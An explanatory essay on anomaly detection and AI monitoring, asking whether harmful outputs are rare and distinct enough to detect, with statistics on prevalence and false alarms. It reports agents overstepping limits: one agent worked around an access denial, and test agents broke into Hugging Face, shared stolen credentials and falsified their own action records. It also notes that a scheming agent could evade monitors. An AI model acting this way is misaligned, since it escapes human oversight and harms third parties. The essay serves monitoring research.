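# Whether harmful AI outputs are rare enough and distinct enough for anomaly detection

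## Anomaly detection, its two assumptions, and the monitoring of AI systems

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that do not fit the rest of the data. Statisticians have studied the problem since the nineteenth century. Banks now use it to find card fraud, engineers to find faults in spacecraft, and security teams to find intruders on computer networks. *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data* (Goldstein and Uchida, 2016) notes that it often works on unlabelled data, in which nobody has marked the items of interest. This is much of its appeal, because a security team can look for an attack without having seen one like it before.

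Companies that run AI systems face a similar problem. Among a very large number of harmless replies and actions, a few may cause harm or break the operator's stated safety policy. These are harmful outputs, and operators want to find them without knowing in advance what each will look like. An operator who uses anomaly detection for this also adopts its two usual assumptions, that harmful outputs are rare and that a detector can tell them apart from normal data.

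### A camera and its traffic

A home security camera is a good first case because its behaviour is regular. *A Comparative Study of Recent Advances in Internet of Intrusion Detection Things* (Rezk, Harb and colleagues, 2026) uses one to illustrate intrusion detection in the Internet of Things (IoT), everyday devices with a network connection. The camera uploads images periodically, and an excessive upload outside the regular intervals raises an alert.

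Suppose the camera sends a still image to a storage server every ten minutes and checks a second server for software updates at 3 a.m. each night. Over thirty days the home's router records 4,320 image uploads and 30 update checks. That record is the baseline, the data from which a detector learns what is normal.

The detector then needs a model of the baseline. One of the simplest comes from Goldstein and Dengel (2012), in *Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS)*, who draw a separate bar chart for each feature of the data. Take two features, the destination of a message and its size. In the first chart the storage server's bar is 144 times as high as the update server's. In the second, image-sized messages outnumber the short update checks by the same ratio. Goldstein and Dengel scale each chart so that its tallest bar has height 1, and then add up one term per feature. With two features,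 whose bars have heights h₁ and h₂ for the message in question, the sum is:

score = log(1/h₁) + log(1/h₂)

A routine image upload falls under the tallest bar in both charts and scores 0. The nightly update check falls under a bar of height 1/144 in both, which gives a score of about 4.3 using base-ten logarithms. Suppose the camera then sends a huge file to an address it has never contacted. Both bars are empty, and the formula cannot divide by zero, so suppose also that the detector gives every empty bar a height of 1/10,000. The score is then 8. This anomaly score measures how far an observation departs from normal data, and it can be computed without examples of attacks. The owner sets a threshold, say 6, and the system raises an alert for any score above it. A threshold of 4 would also catch the strange upload, but the update check would set off an alert every night at 3 a.m.

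An anomaly is an observation that departs from a model of normal data, so whether an observation is an anomaly depends on the model as much as on the observation. Suppose an intruder takes over the update server and makes the camera send its images there. The baseline contains no such event, but the event scores only about 2.2, less than the harmless nightly check, because the destination and size are each familiar. Only the combination is new, and Goldstein and Dengel's method treats features as independent, a loss of precision they accept in exchange for speed. A model of destination and size together would have flagged the event.

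### Denning's premise and its later forms

Signature-based detection compares traffic with a database of known attacks, so it misses any that nobody has recorded yet. Anomaly detection is meant to catch those. It rests on a premise that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out in 1987, that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves abnormal use of the system, and therefore "security violations could be detected from abnormal patterns of system usage". Gates and Taylor (2006) quote this passage in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* and point out that Denning was writing about intrusions on a single computer. Denning also left open whether the method can distinguish anomalies caused by intrusions from other anomalies, and whether it catches most intrusions or misses a significant proportion. Gates and Taylor complained that nineteen years later researchers had not tried to answer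 either question.

Best, Foo and Tian (2022) state the premise more compactly in *A Hybrid Approach*, where they look for attacks on IoT devices such as connected fridges and garage doors. Their two main assumptions are that anomalies occur rarely and that they are distinguishable from normal data. They cite *IoT Load Classification and Anomaly Warning in ELV DC Pico-grids*, in which Quek, Woo and Logenthiran (2020) monitored the current in small low-voltage circuits for signs of failing lamps and air conditioners, not for attacks. Quek and colleagues took the two assumptions from Goldstein and Dengel, who wrote, in effect, that anomalies occur "only very rarely" in the data and that their features differ "significantly" from those of normal instances.

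All three papers state the assumptions as premises for an algorithm. The change of subject from failing lamps to intruders matters because intruders, unlike lamps, disguise their behavior. *Anomaly Detection*, a survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), lists as one of the field's main difficulties that malicious adversaries adapt until their activity appears normal.

If an anomaly is defined as whatever departs from a model of normal data, then "anomalies are distinguishable from normal data" is true by definition and therefore uninformative. The assumption is informative only if it is about what the operator wants to find, which here is harmful outputs. For AI systems, the two assumptions are then that harmful outputs make up a small share of all outputs, and that some stated kind of detector can distinguish them from harmless ones better than chance. The second is deliberately weaker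 than Goldstein and Dengel's "significantly". How much better than chance a detector must be depends on what the operator wants to do with its alerts.

### Three claims about attacks

Gates and Taylor distinguish three claims that intrusion researchers often conflate: that attacks are anomalous, that attacks are rare, and that anomalous activity is malicious. The camera example shows how each can be false while the other two are true.

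An intruder who steals the owner's password and views the images on the storage server does not change the camera's traffic, so the attack is not anomalous in that traffic. A hijacked camera that joins a flood of requests against a website is anomalous compared with last month's baseline, but attack messages may soon be as common as ordinary ones. Leung and Leckie (2005), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Network Intrusion Detection*, acknowledge that their method, which looks for intrusions in unlabelled data, has difficulty when a flood is about as frequent as normal traffic. (Gates and Taylor doubt that attacks on networks are rare in general, given how much scanning goes on.) An owner who switches to another storage company sends the camera's images to a new address, which is anomalous but harmless.

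The claim that attacks are anomalous is easy to confuse with the claim that anomalous activity is malicious, because the two use similar words. The first is about the fraction of attacks that look unusual, while the second is about the fraction of unusual events that are attacks. Every attack could be unusual even if nearly all unusual events were benign.

Gates and Taylor define "anomalous" statistically, for instance as more than two standard deviations from baseline activity. They decline to define "malicious" because its meaning depends on each site's policy. File sharing may violate policy on a military network but be normal at a university, and traffic data cannot determine which policy is right.

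### Single events, circumstances and sequences

The huge upload to an unknown address is what Chandola and colleagues call a point anomaly, a single observation that differs from all the rest. A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its circumstances. For example, an update check is normal at 3 a.m. but unusual at noon, and the two bar charts above would not show the difference because they leave out the time of day. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a shopper who spends $1,000 a week at Christmas and $100 in other weeks, for whom a $1,000 bill would be unusual in July.

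In a collective anomaly, a group of observations is anomalous together, though each may be ordinary by itself. Quek and colleagues found one in an air conditioner with a fault that made it switch repeatedly between fan and fan with cooling. Each reading matched a normal mode, so a detector that judged readings one at a time raised no warning. The researchers detected the fault by counting mode changes within blocks of thirty readings, taken one per second, and waiting for several suspicious results in a row. This delayed the warning slightly.

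### What the detector learns from

The labels available during training determine how much a detector depends on attacks being rare and in what sense it needs them to be distinguishable. Chandola and colleagues describe three settings.

An unsupervised detection algorithm receives a single unlabeled dataset and treats whatever is sparse or far from the rest as anomalous. This setting depends fully on both assumptions. Chandola and colleagues warn that false alarms become common when normal instances are not far more frequent than anomalies.

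In semi-supervised detection, as they use the term, the training data carry labels for the normal class only. The camera's detector is semi-supervised if somebody has confirmed that the month's record is normal. Attacks then no longer need to be rare, because each of a thousand strange uploads tomorrow would score as high as a single one would. They must still differ from the baseline, and there is a demanding third assumption that the baseline is free of attacks and stays representative. Quek and colleagues leave it to the user to ensure that no fault occurs during training. Many operators cannot do that and train on an unchecked sample instead. Chandola and colleagues allow for this, provided the sample contains very few anomalies and the model is robust to them, so anomalies must still be rare in the training data.

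Supervised detection trains a classifier on labelled examples of attacks and harmless activity. It does not need attacks to be rare, and rarity makes training harder because it leaves fewer examples to learn from. Attacks also do not need to look unusual, as long as they differ from harmless activity in some way that appears in the examples. The examples must resemble future attacks, however, and such examples are hard to get. Some researchers make up for the shortage by injecting artificial anomalies into normal data.

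The label "anomaly detection" does not reliably show which of these settings applies. Best and colleagues use it for an algorithm whose final stage is a classifier trained on named types of attack, such as ransomware and password cracking.

### Monitoring an AI system in use

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define monitoring as any kind of measurement of an AI system that is at least partly in operation. Their six categories of monitoring range from whether the system still works as intended to whether it promotes human flourishing. The security category covers attacks and misuse. They found that validated methods and common terms were still at an early stage. A narrower definition is enough for harmful outputs, in which a monitor is any automatic check on the inputs,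 outputs, actions or internal activity of an AI system in use.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A monitor can read the user's request before the model answers, or the reply as it appears. It can also read the reasoning that many models write out before replying, and the tool calls and results of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Finally, a monitor can examine activations, the internal numbers that the network computes while it processes each token.

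*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of monitor by their input. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the first model's activations as input. It needs little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. The paper's probe gives each token a harm score between 0 and 1 and raises an alert at the first token whose score exceeds a threshold.

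Like the camera, the probe has a score, a threshold and an alert. But the camera's score measures distance from a baseline, while the probe is a classifier trained on more than a million chunks of agents' conversations, labelled harmful or harmless. The labels follow a policy, much as Gates and Taylor's "malicious" does. Under the probe's policy, penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system to find its weaknesses, counts as harmful only when the purpose is offensive or malicious.

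Text monitors often work from a written instruction. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, append the user's text to a fixed prompt and have a language model return a verdict. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests two versions of such monitors, one that answers only yes or no and one that must also quote its evidence. A prompted monitor doesn't fit neatly into any of the three learning settings, because it has no baseline and doesn't need training on labelled examples for the task. It relies on a description of harm and on what the language model learned in its general training.

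Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind also combine the two kinds in a cascade. The probe scores every request. Requests with low scores pass, those with high scores are flagged, and those with inconclusive scores in between go to the slower, more expensive language model. Their work informed the probes that Google put into its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

Anomaly detectors in the stricter sense are also used on AI agents. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes one that labels an agent's run normal or abnormal using only the input and output of each tool call and the order of the calls. A network gateway can collect these without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning, so this is similar to the router that monitors the camera. The order matters because harm in an agent's run may be collective. Reading a file of passwords, compressing a folder and uploading it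 can each be a routine step, even when together they cause harm.

This line of work is young. A review of agent security, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports that none of the approaches it reviewed directly addressed anomaly detection at the execution level. *TrajAD* (2026) reports a shortage of data that contrast normal runs with anomalous ones. It creates labelled examples of both by taking correct runs, altering a step and letting the run continue from there. It therefore works in the supervised setting, with artificial anomalies.

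### Counting a monitor's errors

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 replies, and a careful reader then goes through all of them and establishes which were harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless replies | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of monitored items that are harmful, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 18 out of 67, or about 27%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 94.9%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score 98%.

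Gates and Taylor's three claims correspond to these measures. The claim that attacks are anomalous relates to an anomaly detector's detection rate, the claim that attacks are rare to their prevalence, and the claim that anomalous activity is malicious to the detector's precision.

These figures all need a stated unit. If the 1,000 replies came from 100 conversations, and all 20 harmful replies came from five of those conversations, prevalence would be 2% by reply and 5% by conversation. Published results sometimes mix units. Alfano and colleagues report that their probe detects 93.1% of harmful chunks when they set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless traces. A trace is a whole recorded interaction and a chunk is one piece of it, so the two percentages should not be used in the same table of counts.

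The detection rate and the false positive rate both change with the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. If two harmful replies score 8 and 3, and three harmless ones score 0, 2 and 4, the harmful reply scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Adding more harmless replies with the same distribution of scores would leave the AUROC unchanged, so it doesn't measure prevalence and, by itself, can't be used to determine precision.

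Goldstein and Dengel used it to compare their bar-chart score with ten other methods. On one data set, whose anomalies stand out only against their close neighbours, the bar-chart score reached 0.77, while a method that measures the distance to the nearest neighbours reached 0.99. Anyone who claims that anomalies are or are not distinguishable therefore has to specify the detector.

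## How rare harmful outputs are in deployed systems

A claim that harmful outputs are rare has to specify the unit (such as replies or users), what counts as harmful, and the product, users and period the data come from. Changing any of these can change the rate a great deal.

### One harm counted in different units

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerously wrong medical advice in one reply per million, and each of its million users receives 50 replies a week. A given user then has about a 1 in 385 chance of seeing such a reply over a year, but the service as a whole sends about seven of them a day, or 2,600 a year. Somebody who reads a few thousand replies will almost certainly find none of them.

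The per-user figures assume that bad replies are spread randomly across users. They may cluster, for example because some people ask about the same drug every day. If each affected user receives ten bad replies in a week, only five users (1 in 200,000) are affected instead of 50. The rate per reply is the same either way, so converting it into a rate per user requires data on how the harm is spread.

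### Distressed users and harmful replies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates, in both units, of how often ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of certain mental health problems.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
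| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages. The two figures in the second row also use different definitions. The user figure counts only explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation. These percentages are small, but ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users. The news site The Decoder calculated that 0.07% of them is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

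The table counts people in distress and the messages that show it, not harmful outputs, and ChatGPT may have answered most of those messages well. Multiplying the share of such messages by the share of them that ChatGPT answers badly would give the prevalence of harmful replies, but OpenAI did not publish the second share for real traffic. It estimated that a model update had reduced undesired replies in challenging mental health conversations by 65%, but did not publish the rate before or after the update.

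OpenAI also tested the updated model on more than 1,000 mental health conversations chosen because they were likely to elicit bad replies. It scored 92% of the model's replies as compliant with the desired behaviour, against 27% for the previous version, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. If 8% of replies to real messages with signs of psychosis or mania were also undesired, they would make up 0.0008% of all replies, or 1 in 125,000, though the real share is probably lower.

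Small classifier errors can distort estimates this low. A classifier that wrongly marked one ordinary message in 10,000 would produce a rate of 0.01%, as large as the whole figure for psychosis and mania. People also disagree about which replies are bad. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether replies were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

### Severe cases in Claude conversations

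Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) came closer to counting harmful outputs in *Who's in Charge?*. They studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, looking for disempowerment. They use the term for conversations that leave users with false beliefs about reality, or with value judgements or actions that do not fit their own values. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest from none to severe.

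Sharma and colleagues found that the most common severe problem was what they call reality distortion potential, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations. A conversation receives this grade if the AI confirms delusional beliefs, such as belief in a government plot, or provides fabricated information. They calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have this problem.

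The researchers use the word "potential" because a transcript shows what Claude wrote but often not what the user came to believe. They searched moderate and severe cases for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048% of all conversations, they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message Claude had drafted. They consider these figures lower bounds, since people who regret following an AI's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

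Of the three types of potential in the study, reality distortion is closest to a harmful output, because its grade depends on what the AI wrote. The severe grade for value judgements instead describes a user who systematically hands moral judgement to the AI. Sharma and colleagues counted vulnerable users separately. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, more than four times the rate of severe reality distortion potential, so an operator who counted vulnerable users as harmful outputs would get a much higher rate.

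The study also excludes conversations with users who showed malicious intent, on the ground that a model should not empower someone's harmful aims. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from its figures about misuse such as help with cyberattacks. Counting malicious users would not show how often misuse produces harmful outputs, because a malicious request produces none if the model refuses it.

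The rate depends heavily on what people use the model for. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of the traffic, so the overall rate partly reflects how many of Claude's users write code. In a companionship app, the same model's rate might well be several times as high.

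I would not put much weight on the second decimal of 0.076% either.

The larger model's grade was within one level of a human's in over 95% of validation cases, but severe and moderate are only one level apart. The screening step also missed a little over 10% of the conversations that should have been graded.

### Why a flag rate is not a prevalence

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents gives a much smaller number, but of a different kind. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. A GPT-5.4 monitor reviewed each run after it ended, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and assigned a severity level to anything suspicious. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest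 level, which is reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an AI pursues hidden aims.

If there were 20 million runs, the monitor raised a moderate alert in about 1 in 20,000. This is a flag rate, the share of items that a monitor flags, and it mixes correct flags with mistaken ones:

flag rate = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

In the earlier example of 1,000 replies, the flag rate was 6.7%, more than three times the prevalence of 2%. An operator who knows both error rates can work backwards:

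prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

For the coding agents, neither error rate is public, and OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in real traffic. Even if half of the 1,000 alerts came from tests and the other 500 were all correct, the number of actual cases would depend on the share the monitor detects. There would be about 556 cases, or 1 in 36,000 runs, if it detects 90% of such behaviour, and 10,000 cases, or 1 in 2,000 runs, if it detects 5%.

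According to Tarre, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is some evidence that it detects a lot. But employees report what they notice, and those cases are probably easier for a monitor to detect too. Just under 0.1% of traffic is also not monitored, mostly in custom or local setups. Out of 20 million runs, that could be almost 20,000, about twenty times the number of moderate alerts.

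### What a clean sample proves

An operator can avoid the problem of unknown error rates by having careful readers check a random sample. Often they will find nothing harmful, which does not prove that the prevalence is zero. If the true prevalence is p, the chance that n independent random items are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

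(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a sample of 1,000 replies contains no harmful ones, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is about 0.3%, four times the rate of severe reality distortion potential that Sharma and colleagues found. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check 300,000 replies and find none harmful. At a minute per reply, that would take 5,000 hours.

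The rule assumes that whoever checks the items recognises every harmful one. If that were true of OpenAI's monitor, the absence of top-level alerts in 20 million runs would give a bound of 1 in 6.7 million. If the monitor detects only a share d of harmful runs, the bound rises to 3/(d × n), where n is the number of runs. At a detection rate of 10%, that is 1 in 670,000, or about 30 of the 20 million runs. A scheming agent might also hide from the monitor, and if d is close to zero, the absence of alerts is very weak evidence that harmful runs are rare.

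The rule also assumes that the items are independent, but incidents in different runs of the same agent often share a cause. In one case that Tarre describes, an agent was denied access to something and tried several ways around the restriction. OpenAI found that the wording of its developer prompt, the standing instructions given to the agent, had encouraged this. Changing the wording made similar incidents less frequent. An operator therefore learns less about what will happen under the next prompt from a thousand runs under one prompt than from a thousand independent runs.

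### Forecasting harm too rare to sample

The rule of three uses only whether each reply was harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each query. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse the same request ninety-nine times and comply the hundredth time. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled response to it shows the behaviour in question. The average of this probability over all the queries that users send is the expected prevalence per reply.

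Small elicitation probabilities add up. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each receives one reply, the chance that at least one reply shows the behaviour is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. A tester who tried any one of those queries a hundred times would almost certainly see no harmful output.

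Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, which a small test set is unlikely to contain. Jones and colleagues estimate them by extrapolation. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. A test with 1,000 queries can give a rough estimate of Q(1,000), but a deployment with 100,000 queries calls for Q(100,000). To get there, they first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

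ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For large ψ, and under fairly general conditions, log S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope a. At the score that one query in n exceeds, S is 1/n, so:

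−log n = aψ + b, and therefore ψ = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper prints the last formula with the sign of b reversed, which does not follow from the step before.) Converting the score back into a probability gives a power law:

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

This means that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so each tenfold step multiplies it by two thirds. Two more steps take it to 2.67 and then to 1.78. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, although no query in the test had a probability near that.

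To test this method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to elicit instructions for making the substance. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and used it to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes much less compute than sampling many replies and judging each.

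Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including test sets as small as 100 queries, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been far larger. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error of this size made little absolute difference. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make developers think a system is safer than it is.

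In a smaller but more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies to each query and checked them for a keyword specific to the substance. Their predictions of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users change what they ask for or attackers adapt to the model. Their largest simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times the size of the test, while real ones can involve billions of queries. The method is a good way to forecast harm in more of the same traffic, but it may not predict how rare harm will be next year if the traffic changes.

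### When attacks on networks are common

In network security, the assumption of rarity fails most clearly for scanning, in which a remote computer tries many addresses to see which answer. Gates and Taylor quote a study of traffic at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. On one arbitrarily chosen day, 138 remote computers each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. Together they made about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of successful incoming connections from all sources.

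Whether attacks on this network are common depends on what is counted. If each scan attempt is an attack, attacks outnumber successful connections by more than two to one. But the 138 attacking computers may be a small fraction of all the computers that contacted the laboratory that day. Some sites also consider scanning a nuisance rather than an attack. Gates and Taylor even suggest that anomaly detection might be used to find the legitimate traffic, leaving the majority of traffic for further analysis.

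Data sets made for testing intrusion detectors can't show how common attacks are, because their share of attacks depends on how many the researchers chose to run. For example, *Towards the Development of Realistic Botnet Dataset in the Internet of Things* (2018) introduced Bot-IoT for research on botnets, which are groups of hijacked devices under an attacker's control. Bot-IoT combines legitimate and simulated traffic from IoT devices with various types of attack, recorded on a testbed. A detector that does well on that mixture may face a very different one when it monitors real cameras and fridges in a home.

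### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports counts that yield several very different rates. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

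The participants were 58% of the agents on the message board, but only about 2.3% of all agents if OpenAI launched 30,000 in total. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

The measured rate also depended on the definition. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its set of transcripts had expressed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scoring. About 7% of the transcripts showed clear evidence that an agent had falsified part of the record.

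These rates do not carry over to ordinary products. OpenAI's technical report on the incident notes that the agents ran without the safeguards and system prompts used in deployment. But harmful runs can depend on one another in ordinary products too. In the incident, agents shared stolen credentials and working methods on the board, and others joined partly because they were inclined to help their peers. Somebody who had checked 3,000 independent runs in a quieter month and found no such attack could have put the upper bound on the rate at 0.1%. That bound might have been right for that month, but it would not have applied to the afternoon of 11 July, when the vast majority of agents then using the board were taking part.

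### Grok's images

At the start of 2026, harmful outputs became common in Grok, the widely used chatbot on the social network X. Users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women and children to undress them or put them in bikinis, and would post the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

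Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised, each using its own definition. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and counted people of any sex or age who were in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) counted people in minimal attire.

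| Estimate by | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |

The highest of these figures comes from a sample of 12,995 images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Some of the images that Conger and colleagues counted may have been harmless, since a picture of a person in swimwear can be made with that person's consent. But even if only one in four was harmful, the prevalence would have been about 10%. The operator's policy doesn't give a firmer definition of harm, because it changed. X announced only after the surge that it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing such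 as bikinis.

Sexualised images of children, a worse category, were rare in the same data. The Center for Countering Digital Hate identified 101 in its sample, or about 0.5%. It estimated from this that Grok had produced more than 23,000 of them in eleven days, or about 2,100 a day. An anomaly detector could reasonably treat these images as rare, but not sexualised images in general.

### What a fixed quota misses

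High prevalence does the most damage to detectors that flag a fixed share of items. Such a detector ranks everything by anomaly score and flags, say, the strangest 1%. Out of 10,000 replies it flags 100. If 5% of the replies are harmful, there are 500 harmful ones, so even a perfect ranking would catch only 100 of them, a fifth. In general, when the flagged share is smaller than the prevalence:

detection rate ≤ flagged share / prevalence

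Conger and colleagues estimated that 41% of Grok's images were sexualised images of women. At that rate, a detector that flagged 1% of all images could have caught at most 2.4% of the sexualised ones. When harmful items are rarer than the share flagged, a detector could catch all of them, but some of its flags must then fall on harmless items.

Human review often has a quota too, usually a number of items rather than a share of outputs. Before the surge, Grok posted about 35,000 images a day, so a team able to review 350 a day could have checked 1% of them. During the surge, it posted about 490,000 a day, and the same team could have checked 0.07%. About 200,000 sexualised images of women appeared each day, so the team would have seen at most one in 570 of them, even if the detector had sent it nothing else.

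A fixed threshold, like the one on the home camera's detector, avoids this ceiling as long as harmful items still score as unusual. They may stop doing so if the operator retrains the detector on data from the surge.

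## What rarity does to false alarms

A detector that learns from unchecked traffic works better when harm is rare. Suppose a detector like the home camera's makes a bar chart of one feature, with all harmless replies in one bar and all harmful replies in another. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, the harmful bar is about 1/10,000 as high as the harmless one, and a harmful reply scores 4. If 41% of replies are harmful, similar to the share in the surge of Grok's images, the score falls to 0.16, so a harmful reply looks normal.

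But the rarity of harmful replies also means that a small error rate on the many harmless ones is enough to produce more false alarms than true ones.

### Precision from Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem derives precision from the detection rate and the prevalence:

P(harmful | flagged) = P(harmful) × P(flagged | harmful) / P(flagged)

On the right, P(harmful) is the prevalence p, and P(flagged | harmful) is the detection rate d. The denominator is the flag rate, which also depends on the false positive rate f. Written out in full:

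precision = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The same relation is simpler as odds:

true alarms / false alarms = p/(1 − p) × d/f

A flag multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by d/f, the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. For a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, that factor is 18. If half of all items are harmful, there are 18 true alarms for every false one, so precision is 95%. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, there are 18 true alarms for every 9,999 false ones, so precision is 0.18%.

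*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) shows the same effect in real data. A small Llama model judged online comments one at a time. About 11% of the comments were toxic, and the model flagged 98% of those, with a precision of 28%. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser removed harmless comments until the two groups were equal in size, precision rose to 76%, although the detection rate was still 98% and the model was no better at the task.

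### Axelsson's argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that the false positive rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. In Axelsson's example, a medical test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

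Axelsson then imagined a computer installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Each day it produces 1,000,000 log records, and there are two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. The prevalence is therefore 20 in a million.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

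Losing nearly a third of the detections lowers precision by only eight percentage points, while a hundredfold rise in the false positive rate lowers it almost to zero.

Axelsson treated each group of ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day. A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 then means about 100 false alarms a day. A security officer might have time to investigate them all, but Axelsson expected the officer to soon learn to ignore every alarm. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most people no longer trust an alarm once half its alerts are false. Axelsson knew of no such experiments in computer security.

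Axelsson assumed the prevalence and called for measurements. The comparison with real detectors was also limited. The only two programs that Axelsson classed as anomaly detectors came from a single study, and their false positive rates were at least ten times too high. Some other systems came close to the target.

When harmful outputs are this rare, an output that raises no alarm is almost always harmless, but that would be true even if the detector never raised an alarm.

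### The same calculation for an activation probe

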